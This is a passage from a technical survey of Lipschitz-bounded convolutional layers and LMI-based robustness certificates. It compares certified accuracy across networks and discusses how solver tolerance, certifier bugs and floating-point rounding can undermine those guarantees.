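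When the LMI is loose, this construction excludes some safe kernels. The 2-by-3 kernel from the last section has a Lipschitz constant of 4, but the compact LMI certifies only a bound of 5.66. With a preset bound of 4 and X = 1, the formula can produce that kernel only with its weights scaled down to 71% of their size. With three or more channels, Step 4 can exclude additional layers because its row-sum rule is stricter than positive definiteness.

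*LipSSM* does not need the Gramian because it also learns A and B. After a change of coordinates, its LMI requires only that the matrix made of A, B, C and D has spectral norm at most 1 and that 2Λ − X has no negative eigenvalue. A variant of the Cayley transform enforces the norm condition. This suits state-space layers with long memory, but a convolution needs A and B to keep their shift structure.

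### Accuracy on handwritten digits

*LipKernel* reports accuracy only for MNIST, with the images enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels. Its first network, 2C2F, has two strided 4-by-4 convolutions with 16 and 32 channels, followed by fully connected layers with 100 and 10 neurons. The second, 2CP2F, uses stride 1 and average pooling instead. All networks use ReLUs and train for 20 passes through the data, and results are averaged over three initializations. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

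| 2C2F layers | Preset bound | Accuracy | Certified, ε = 36/255 | Certified, ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 1 | 94.6% | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Sandwich | 1 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| LipKernel | 1 | 96.6% | 95.6% | 92.6% |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 2 | 97.7% | 96.3% | 91.8% |
| Sandwich | 2 | 98.9% | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| LipKernel | 2 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 4 | 98.8% | 97.4% | 88.6% |
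| Sandwich | 4 | 99.3% | 98.4% | 93.6% |
| LipKernel | 4 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 91.3% |

An unconstrained network reached 99.0% accuracy and 0% certified accuracy. LipKernel led orthogonal layers by two points at the tightest bound, but its lead nearly disappeared at a bound of 4, except at the larger radius. Sandwich layers did better in every row. At a bound of 4, LipKernel was also less accurate than orthogonal layers when an attacker could change each image by a distance of 2, with 49.6% accuracy against 56.0%.

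On 2CP2F, LipKernel had higher ordinary accuracy than AOL (almost-orthogonal) layers at every bound, for example 91.7% against 88.7% at a bound of 1. But for ε = 108/255, AOL had higher certified accuracy at bounds of 2 and 4.

The preset bounds were fairly tight. For 2C2F with a bound of 1, a search found a lower bound of 0.952 on LipKernel's Lipschitz constant. For 2CP2F it found only 0.759, which suggests that pooling makes the preset bound looser.

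### What other layers enforce

Most Lipschitz-bounded networks restrict each layer separately to a Lipschitz constant of 1. The following comparison draws on *LipKernel* and *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026).

| Layer | What it enforces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | largest singular value about 1 | estimate of the norm can be too low |
| AOL | largest singular value at most 1 | separate limit on every layer |
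| Cayley, BRO | all singular values 1 | Fourier transforms; Cayley also needs circular padding |
| SOC | all singular values 1, up to truncation | series evaluated for every input |
| SLL | LMI for one residual block | separate limit on every block |
| Sandwich | LMIs linked by X | Fourier transforms, circular padding |
| LipKernel | LMIs linked by X | matrix inverses during training |

Requiring every weight matrix to have norm 1 can make a network less expressive. *LipKernel* compares such a network with the two-neuron tanh network from earlier, which satisfies the LMIs for γ = 1 although its product bound is 2. Between −π/2 and 0, the earlier network rises by 1.05, close to the rise of 1 in the cosine it approximates, while the network with norm-1 matrices rises by only 0.35.

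SLL (SDP-based Lipschitz layer) is also derived from an LMI. It computes y = u − 2WD⁻¹σ(Wᵀu + b), where D is a positive diagonal matrix. Substituting this into the earlier residual rule, with X₋ = X = I and Λ = 2D⁻¹, makes the off-diagonal blocks zero. The remaining condition is that D − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue, which a row-sum rule like the one in step 4 ensures. With W = D = 1, b = 0 and a ReLU, the layer computes −|u|, so its Lipschitz bound of 1 is exact. However, because X is the identity on both sides of each block, higher sensitivity to some channels in one block cannot be offset by lower sensitivity to them in a neighbouring block.

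SLL allows only one activation layer inside the residual block. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) removes this limit by factoring the block's large LMI into a triangular matrix, a block-diagonal matrix and the transpose of the triangular matrix. The inequality then holds as long as the diagonal blocks are positive. The paper reports accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL on 121 UCI data sets, which contain tables rather than images.

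LipKernel layers are clearly faster at inference than layers computed in the Fourier domain. On a notebook computer with random weights, LipKernel layers took from under 1 millisecond to about 100 milliseconds, depending on the number of channels and the image size, while Sandwich and orthogonal Cayley layers took from about 10 milliseconds to over 10 seconds. *LipKernel* attributes this gap partly to matrix inverses at inference. Part of the gap may be avoidable, because Brau and colleagues point out that the constrained matrices can be computed once after training and stored. Each layer would still need a Fourier transform and its inverse, and the stored matrices are large. For 64 channels on a 32-by-32 image, they have about 4.2 million complex entries, compared with 36,864 weights in a 3-by-3 kernel.

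### Projecting onto the LMI

*LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) enforces LMIs by correcting a network's output. Its final layer moves the output towards the nearest point that satisfies a given LMI by alternating between solving linear equations and replacing a matrix's negative eigenvalues with zero. The iteration converges to a feasible point, and gradients can pass through the layer during training.

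LMI-Net was tested on linear control systems with two states. In the first task, the network had to find an ellipse that the state cannot leave despite disturbances. On systems with slower dynamics than those in training, a network trained only with a penalty violated the LMI in 94.4% of cases, while LMI-Net had no violations after 2,000 iterations. In the second task, the network also had to design a controller. On systems more unstable than those in training, 3.4% of LMI-Net's answers still violated the LMI after 4,000 iterations, so stopping after a fixed number of iterations gives no strict guarantee.

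Tang and colleagues did not test Lipschitz bounds. Their projection requires a matrix inequality that is linear in the unknowns. For a one-axis convolution, the inequality is linear if the products ΛC and ΛD replace C and D as unknowns. In the Roesser model for images, A₁₂ and B₁ also contain kernel weights, so their products with P₁ remain and the inequality is still not linear.

### The leading certified networks

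None of the leading networks in the 2025 and 2026 comparisons uses two-axis dissipativity. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, compared networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The results without extra training images include these:

| Network | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 certified, ε = 36/255 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 certified, ε = 36/255 |
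|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 43.3% | 29.2% |
| SOC | 27 | 76.3% | 62.6% | 47.8% | 34.8% |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 43.7% | 33.7% |
| SLL | 236 | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.8% | 36.7% |
| Sandwich | 26 | – | – | 46.3% | 35.3% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 54.3% | 40.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 57.4% | 44.1% |

BRONet uses orthogonal convolutions in the Fourier domain. LipNeXt replaces convolutions with two operations: it multiplies the channels at each pixel by orthogonal matrices and shifts some channels one pixel sideways, up or down. Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Their optimizer updates the matrices along the set of orthogonal matrices, which made networks with one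 to two billion weights practical. On ImageNet, the largest reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at ε = 36/255.

Data and size now seem to matter more than the type of layer. Hu and colleagues compared networks trained with extra computer-generated images. Seven earlier methods, including Cayley, SLL, SOC and BRO, had certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255. The extra images raised BRO's accuracy by 7.7 points. A LipNeXt with 512 million weights reached 81.7%.

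Sandwich layers are the most similar to LipKernel of the layers in these comparisons. On CIFAR-100 they came within 1.4 points of SLL's certified accuracy with about a ninth of the weights, so linking the layers' LMIs may help on harder images too. LipKernel is not in these comparisons or in the layer table of Brau and colleagues, and its MNIST results are not enough to predict how it would rank.

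## What does the certificate guarantee, and what does it leave open?

A Lipschitz bound for one layer limits how much that layer's output can change, but not how much the prediction can change, because later layers can amplify the difference. If a convolution has γ = 1 and the last fully connected layer multiplies differences by 1,000, a change of 0.01 in the image can still change the class scores by 10. The bound γ applies to the scores, and can support a guarantee about the predicted class, only when the chain of LMIs covers every layer from the pixels to the output.

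### From a score gap to a certified radius

For a given image, let m be the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. An attacker who wants the second class to win has to close this gap. Raising the second score by a and lowering the first by b closes it by a + b, and moves the score vector by at least √(a² + b²). For a fixed distance, a + b is largest when a = b, so a + b is at most √2 times the distance. A change of size δ in the image moves the scores by at most γδ and therefore closes the gap by at most √2γδ. The other classes start further behind, so the same limit covers them. The predicted class stays the same for every change smaller than

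m / (√2 γ),

which is the certified radius of that image.

For the digit network with γ = 18.9 that Gramlich and colleagues analysed, an image with m = 10 has a certified radius of about 0.37. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one pixel by 0.37, or 95 of 255 grey levels, without changing the class. Changing all 784 pixels by the same amount gives a Euclidean distance of 28 times that amount, so the certificate then covers a change of only about 0.013 per pixel, or three grey levels.

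The factor √2 is the best possible if γ is all we know. For example, a network with the two scores u/√2 and −u/√2 has γ = 1 and a gap of √2u. Its class changes at distance u, which is exactly the certified radius.

Bounding how fast the gap between two class scores can change can give a larger radius. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) computes such a bound, called a margin Lipschitz bound L, for each pair of classes. It certifies an image at distance ε if the image's gap to every rival class exceeds the corresponding Lε. To obtain L, it replaces the last weight matrix with the difference between the two classes' rows. The same replacement works in the last LMI of the chain, but it requires one semidefinite program per pair, or 45 for ten digits. As an extreme case, suppose the two scores are u + 5 and u. Then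 γ = √2 and the first formula gives a radius of 2.5, but the gap is always 5, so L = 0 and no change to the image can alter the class.

### Input and output scaling

The radius is measured at the input to the certified network. Many image pipelines first subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.3, a radius of 0.37 at the network's input is only 0.37 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11 on the original pixel scale. If each colour channel has its own standard deviation, multiplying the radius by the smallest one gives a safe radius for the original picture. Enlarging pictures by copying each pixel into a 2-by-2 block also doubles the distance between any two pictures, so the radius for the original picture is half the radius for the enlarged one.

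Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies both m and γ by 10, so rescaling the output doesn't change the radius. A small γ therefore shows that a network is robust only if the gaps are large in comparison. The gap m must also be measured on the output that γ applies to. If γ applies to the raw scores, m can't be the difference between two probabilities computed from them.

### Certified accuracy

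Each image has its own radius. Certified accuracy summarizes these radii as the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a radius of at least ε. Tobler and colleagues call it verified robust accuracy. With γ = 18.9 and ε = 36/255, a correctly classified image counts toward this share if its gap exceeds about 3.8. No attack within ε can reduce the network's accuracy on the test images below this share. For images outside the test set, certified accuracy is only a statistical estimate.

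The definition has to require correctness separately because the certificate doesn't establish it. For example, a network that answers "7" for every picture has an unlimited certified radius. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that for a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.141, the certifier accepted 46.1% of the test images, but only 36.0% were both certified and correctly classified. About one image in ten therefore had a provably stable wrong answer. On HIGGS, a two-class particle physics data set, one example in five did.

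An image with a small certified radius may still be robust. Attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network changed the class of at least 33.4% of the test images within ε, which leaves 20.5% undecided, meaning neither certified nor successfully attacked. For a digit network, Tobler and colleagues found only 1.7% undecided at ε = 0.3. Both networks were trained to have small Lipschitz bounds. Without such training the undecided share can be far larger, as with the unconstrained network in *LipKernel*, which had 0% certified accuracy.

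### Changes the radius does not cover

Many changes that look small to people are large in Euclidean distance. If a handwritten 1 is a white stroke two pixels wide and 20 pixels long, moving it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels white and 20 black. That is a distance of √40 ≈ 6.3, or 17 times the certified radius of 0.37. Brightening every pixel of a 28-by-28 image by 0.05 gives a distance of 1.4, which is also well outside the radius. Rotations move strokes too, so the certificate covers only very slight ones. To guarantee stability under rotation, one would have to analyse the network over a range of angles instead of a ball of pixel changes.

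The certificate also applies only to one fixed set of weights. Fine-tuning the network, pruning it or storing its weights with fewer bits produces a different network that needs its own certificate.

Failure to find a certificate is weak evidence of a problem. The search may have missed a solution. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* describes an algorithm that returns UNKNOWN when it runs out of rounds, and notes that the LMIs may still be feasible. Even if an LMI has no solution for some γ, the true Lipschitz constant may be below γ, as with the 2-by-3 kernel earlier. If the constant is above γ, this proves only that for some pair of inputs, the scores differ by more than γ times the distance between the inputs, and those inputs may be noise patterns that no camera would record.

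### Checking the solver's answer

So far we have assumed that the matrices satisfy the LMIs exactly, but solvers such as Mosek work in floating-point arithmetic and stop when the violation falls below a tolerance, typically around 10⁻⁸. The smallest γ also lies on the edge of the feasible set, where the LMI matrix has an eigenvalue of zero, so a tiny error can make that eigenvalue negative.

A solver's numerical tolerance can make the claimed Lipschitz bound too small. For the filter y[i] = u[i] + u[i − 1], the LMI matrix has diagonal entries P − 1 and γ² − P − 1 and off-diagonal entries of −1. The true optimum is P = 2 and γ² = 4. Suppose a solver with a coarse tolerance returns P = 2 and γ² = 3.9998. The smallest eigenvalue is then about −0.0001, so the LMI does not hold exactly, and the claimed bound is slightly below the true Lipschitz constant of 2.

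Adding a term for the violation repairs the bound. If the smallest eigenvalue is −δ, the energy lost at each position is at least −δ(|x|² + |u|²). For a one-axis kernel that stores r past inputs, each input appears in the state r times, so the sum of |x|² over all positions is r‖u‖². Repeating the summation argument with this extra term gives γ² + δ(1 + r) as a valid squared bound. In the example, the correction adds 0.0002 and brings the squared bound back to 4. A similar correction exists for image kernels, because their states are also finite weighted sums of inputs.

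A cleaner method is to solve the program, raise γ² slightly and check the result without the solver. Every number stored in a computer is an exact fraction, so a program can do Gaussian elimination on the LMI matrix in exact arithmetic. If all the pivots are positive, the matrix is positive definite. With P = 2 and γ² = 4.01, the pivots are 1 and 0.01, which proves the bound γ ≈ 2.0025. The storage matrices and multipliers need the same check for negative eigenvalues. The proof then doesn't depend on how the solver found its answer. Fractions get long during elimination, so interval arithmetic is faster for large matrices. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds the limits outward.

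For a bound like 18.9, solver tolerance probably affects only unreported digits. Numerical error is a greater risk for bounds in the millions. One of the residual networks in the earlier tests had a γ of 362 million, so γ² ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁷. Neighbouring double-precision numbers of that size are 16 apart, so adding 1 to γ² has no effect. A solver can reduce this problem by rescaling, but a separate check is more useful here than for a small bound.

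### Errors in the certifier

A certifier can also be wrong because of a programming error. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in an earlier program that uses products of spectral norms to certify images. One made the program compute far too small a Lipschitz bound when a layer had small weights. To exploit it, they trained an ordinary digit network, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The network still computed essentially the same function, but the program now reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 supposedly certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set. Another error made the program accept any output whose scores were all equal, whatever ε was.

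They then wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against a formal specification. The certifier computes with exact fractions and bounds the spectral norms by Gram iteration. Its proof takes a few standard facts about matrix norms as axioms. On the digit network, it accepted 95.74% of the test images, almost as many as the unverified program (95.76%). However, finding the spectral norms for a CIFAR-10 network in exact arithmetic took hours.

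Rounding errors in the certifier can also make a certified radius too large. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) describes attacks that exploit this, which succeeded in more than half of the cases for random linear classifiers and in up to 15% for a neural network. The paper recommends interval arithmetic as a remedy.

### Rounding when the network runs

Even an exact certifier's guarantee applies to a network that computes with real numbers, whereas deployed networks round after almost every operation. In single precision (float32), for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, not 1. Rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount no matter how close the inputs are, so the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant.

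Lipschitz bounds are not always loose enough to absorb such errors. Murray found counterexamples for all three of the verified certifier's image networks. With single precision, they occurred at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii, a search of ordinary 8-bit images found no counterexamples.

The result changed when the attacker could choose the weights. Murray added one million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output biases to cancel it. Biases do not affect Lipschitz bounds, so almost nothing changed in exact arithmetic. But in floating-point arithmetic, the large numbers caused rounding errors that hid the small differences between the scores. The digit network kept 98.33% accuracy and the certifier still accepted 9,549 test images at ε = 0.3, but for 24 of them the search found an image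 within that distance that the network classified differently. On CIFAR-10, the same change led to 370 refuted certificates, 7.9% of those issued. An LMI certificate also ignores biases, so it has the same weakness.

Murray's remedy keeps the real-number Lipschitz bound and adds a second term. An image is certified if its gap to each other class exceeds Lε + E, where E bounds how much rounding can change the gap at the image and at every other point within ε. For the digit network, this reduced certified accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.17%. For CIFAR-10, it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, then rose to 27.52% when the certifier also used measurements from a double-precision run of the network. A handwritten-character network with the same architecture lost less than one percentage point, so Murray attributes the loss on CIFAR-10 to the task, whose inputs have a large norm compared with ε. The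 method certified no images in half precision (float16).

Computing the spectral norms for the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds in double precision with tracked errors, compared with tens of hours in exact fractions. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is ordinary Python without a formal proof. The program handles fully connected networks and uses products of spectral norms, not LMIs. A rechecked LMI bound could in principle supply L, but E would still come from the layers' norms.

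Even a bound that includes rounding has to match the arithmetic of the machine that runs the network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note that the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, which can vary from run to run on parallel hardware. They built networks with hidden behaviour that only a particular precision or order of operations triggers, and every verifier they tested failed to detect it. Such networks require a malicious author, so the risk is greatest for someone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a certificate computed elsewhere. Murray assumes standard rounding and leaves hardware-specific routines for future work.

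### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts from a set of inputs, usually a box in which each pixel may vary by a fixed amount. It computes limits on every neuron in the first layer, uses them to compute limits on the second, and continues to the output. If the lower limit on the gap between the predicted class's score and every other class's score is positive, the prediction is the same throughout the set. The best-known tool is α,β-CROWN. When its limits are too loose to show whether the prediction can change, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately.

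This method's answer holds only for the box around one image, so each new image needs a new computation. But like local Lipschitz bounds, the method benefits from ReLUs that stay on or off throughout the box. A global Lipschitz bound needs only one computation for all images, after which certifying an image means comparing a few numbers.

The two kinds of guarantee also cover different sets. For a 28-by-28 image, the Euclidean ball of radius 0.3 contains the box in which each pixel changes by at most 0.3/28 ≈ 0.0107. It also contains changes of up to 0.3 in a single pixel, which the box does not. Murray used this conversion to compare Lipschitz certificates with DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method without splitting. The table shows certified accuracy, with the Lipschitz certifier using its double-precision measurements in the float32 column:

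| Data set | Lipschitz, real numbers | DeepPoly, real numbers | Lipschitz, float32 | DeepPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 49.4% | 79.1% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 41.3% | 27.5% | 3.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 52.1% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3% | 54.5% | 70.1% | 0.7% |

DeepPoly had the easier task, because its box lies inside the ball, and the float32 test counted only part of its rounding error. It still did worse on most of the data sets, but all five networks had been trained for small Lipschitz bounds, which favours the Lipschitz method. The Lipschitz certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, and DeepPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics card.

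These figures do not apply to α,β-CROWN, which computes tighter bounds and can split the problem into cases. Murray lists it among the tools that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations, so the same objections about rounding apply to its certificates.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier itself. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the class with the most votes. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class. If p is above ½, the vote cannot change within the Euclidean distance

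σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

This is also a Lipschitz argument. For any network, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, and the winning class stays the same as long as Φ⁻¹(p) is positive. The Lipschitz bound comes from the noise, so the method doesn't require analysing the layers and works for networks of any size.

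One can only estimate p by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class and the user accepts a failure probability of 0.1%, the sample only establishes that p ≥ 0.99993. The certified radius then cannot exceed about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is. Adding more noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognize.

| | LMI bound | α,β-CROWN | Randomized smoothing |
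|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | all inputs at once | one region at a time | one input at a time |
| Usual distance | Euclidean | largest change in any pixel | Euclidean |
| Certainty | deterministic | deterministic | fails with a chosen small probability |
| Certified classifier | the network itself | the network itself | the vote over noisy copies |
| Work for a new image | one run and a comparison | a new bound computation | thousands of runs |

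### Networks in feedback loops

A bound that holds for all inputs is especially useful when a network's output influences its own future inputs, as in a controller. Let the controlled system, which engineers call the plant, turn a difference Δw in the network's output into a difference of at most g‖Δw‖ in its next inputs. Outside disturbances add a difference Δd. The network's input difference Δv then satisfies

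‖Δv‖ ≤ g‖Δw‖ + ‖Δd‖ ≤ gγ‖Δv‖ + ‖Δd‖.

If gγ is below 1, which is the small-gain condition, rearranging gives ‖Δv‖ ≤ ‖Δd‖/(1 − gγ), so differences cannot grow without limit as they go around the loop. For g = 0.25 and γ = 3, the loop amplifies disturbances by at most a factor of 4. With a looser bound of γ = 5 for the same network and loop, gγ would be 1.25 and this argument would give no bound on the amplification.

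The small-gain condition is often too strict because it reduces the whole network to one number. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* measures the effect on a simulated spacecraft docking with another. A network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrects a linear controller, and the thrusters may deliver up to 5% more or less force than commanded. The full LMI gives an upper bound of 1.15 on the gain from thrust disturbances to position and velocity. The best small-gain bound is 1.79, while a reduced LMI that keeps some of the interaction between network and plant gives 1.23. In a synthetic test, the full LMI ran out of memory on a laptop when the network had 80 layers, but the reduced LMI still worked with 5,000.

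A small incremental gain ensures that two runs with the same disturbances approach each other, but both may keep moving instead of settling down. The same work constructs a loop with a time-varying component in which the runs keep moving even though the LMI holds. If one run converges to a fixed point, all the others converge to it too.

Bound propagation can also check a dissipation inequality directly, without replacing the nonlinearities with quadratic constraints. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, compared the two approaches on an inverted pendulum with limited motor torque. They looked for the largest set of starting angles and speeds from which they could guarantee a given disturbance gain:

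| Method | Certified area (rad · rad/s) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 | 0.03 min |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and storage function | 8.2 | 9 min |
| α,β-CROWN, trained storage function | 10.8 | 36 min |
| α,β-CROWN, trained controller and storage function | 12.5 | 32 min |

In the second row, only the verification method changed, and the area grew 51-fold. An attack search found violations just outside that area, so it could grow almost no further with this controller and storage function. Solving the LMI took about two seconds.

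The factor of 51 overstates what the comparison shows about neural networks, because the LMI also had to approximate the torque limit and the sine in the pendulum's equation, and the controller had only eight ReLUs. Junnarkar and colleagues kept quadratic constraints for the unknown parts of the system, since α,β-CROWN requires an explicit formula. Their certificates cover a bounded region and bounded disturbances, and the numerical check excludes a small neighbourhood of the resting point.

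In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) accept a controller only if it is certified. Training the controller and finding its certificate together is not a convex problem, so they train first and then solve an LMI or run a separate check on a limited region. If the check fails, they train again.

The networks in the docking and pendulum experiments have no convolutional layers. If a convolutional network steered a vehicle from camera images, the loop would also include the mapping from the vehicle's position to the pixels, and the small-gain condition would require a bound on that mapping's gain too. As the shifted pen stroke showed, moving a high-contrast scene by one pixel can change the image by a large Euclidean distance. The mapping's gain is therefore large, so γ would have to be correspondingly small.
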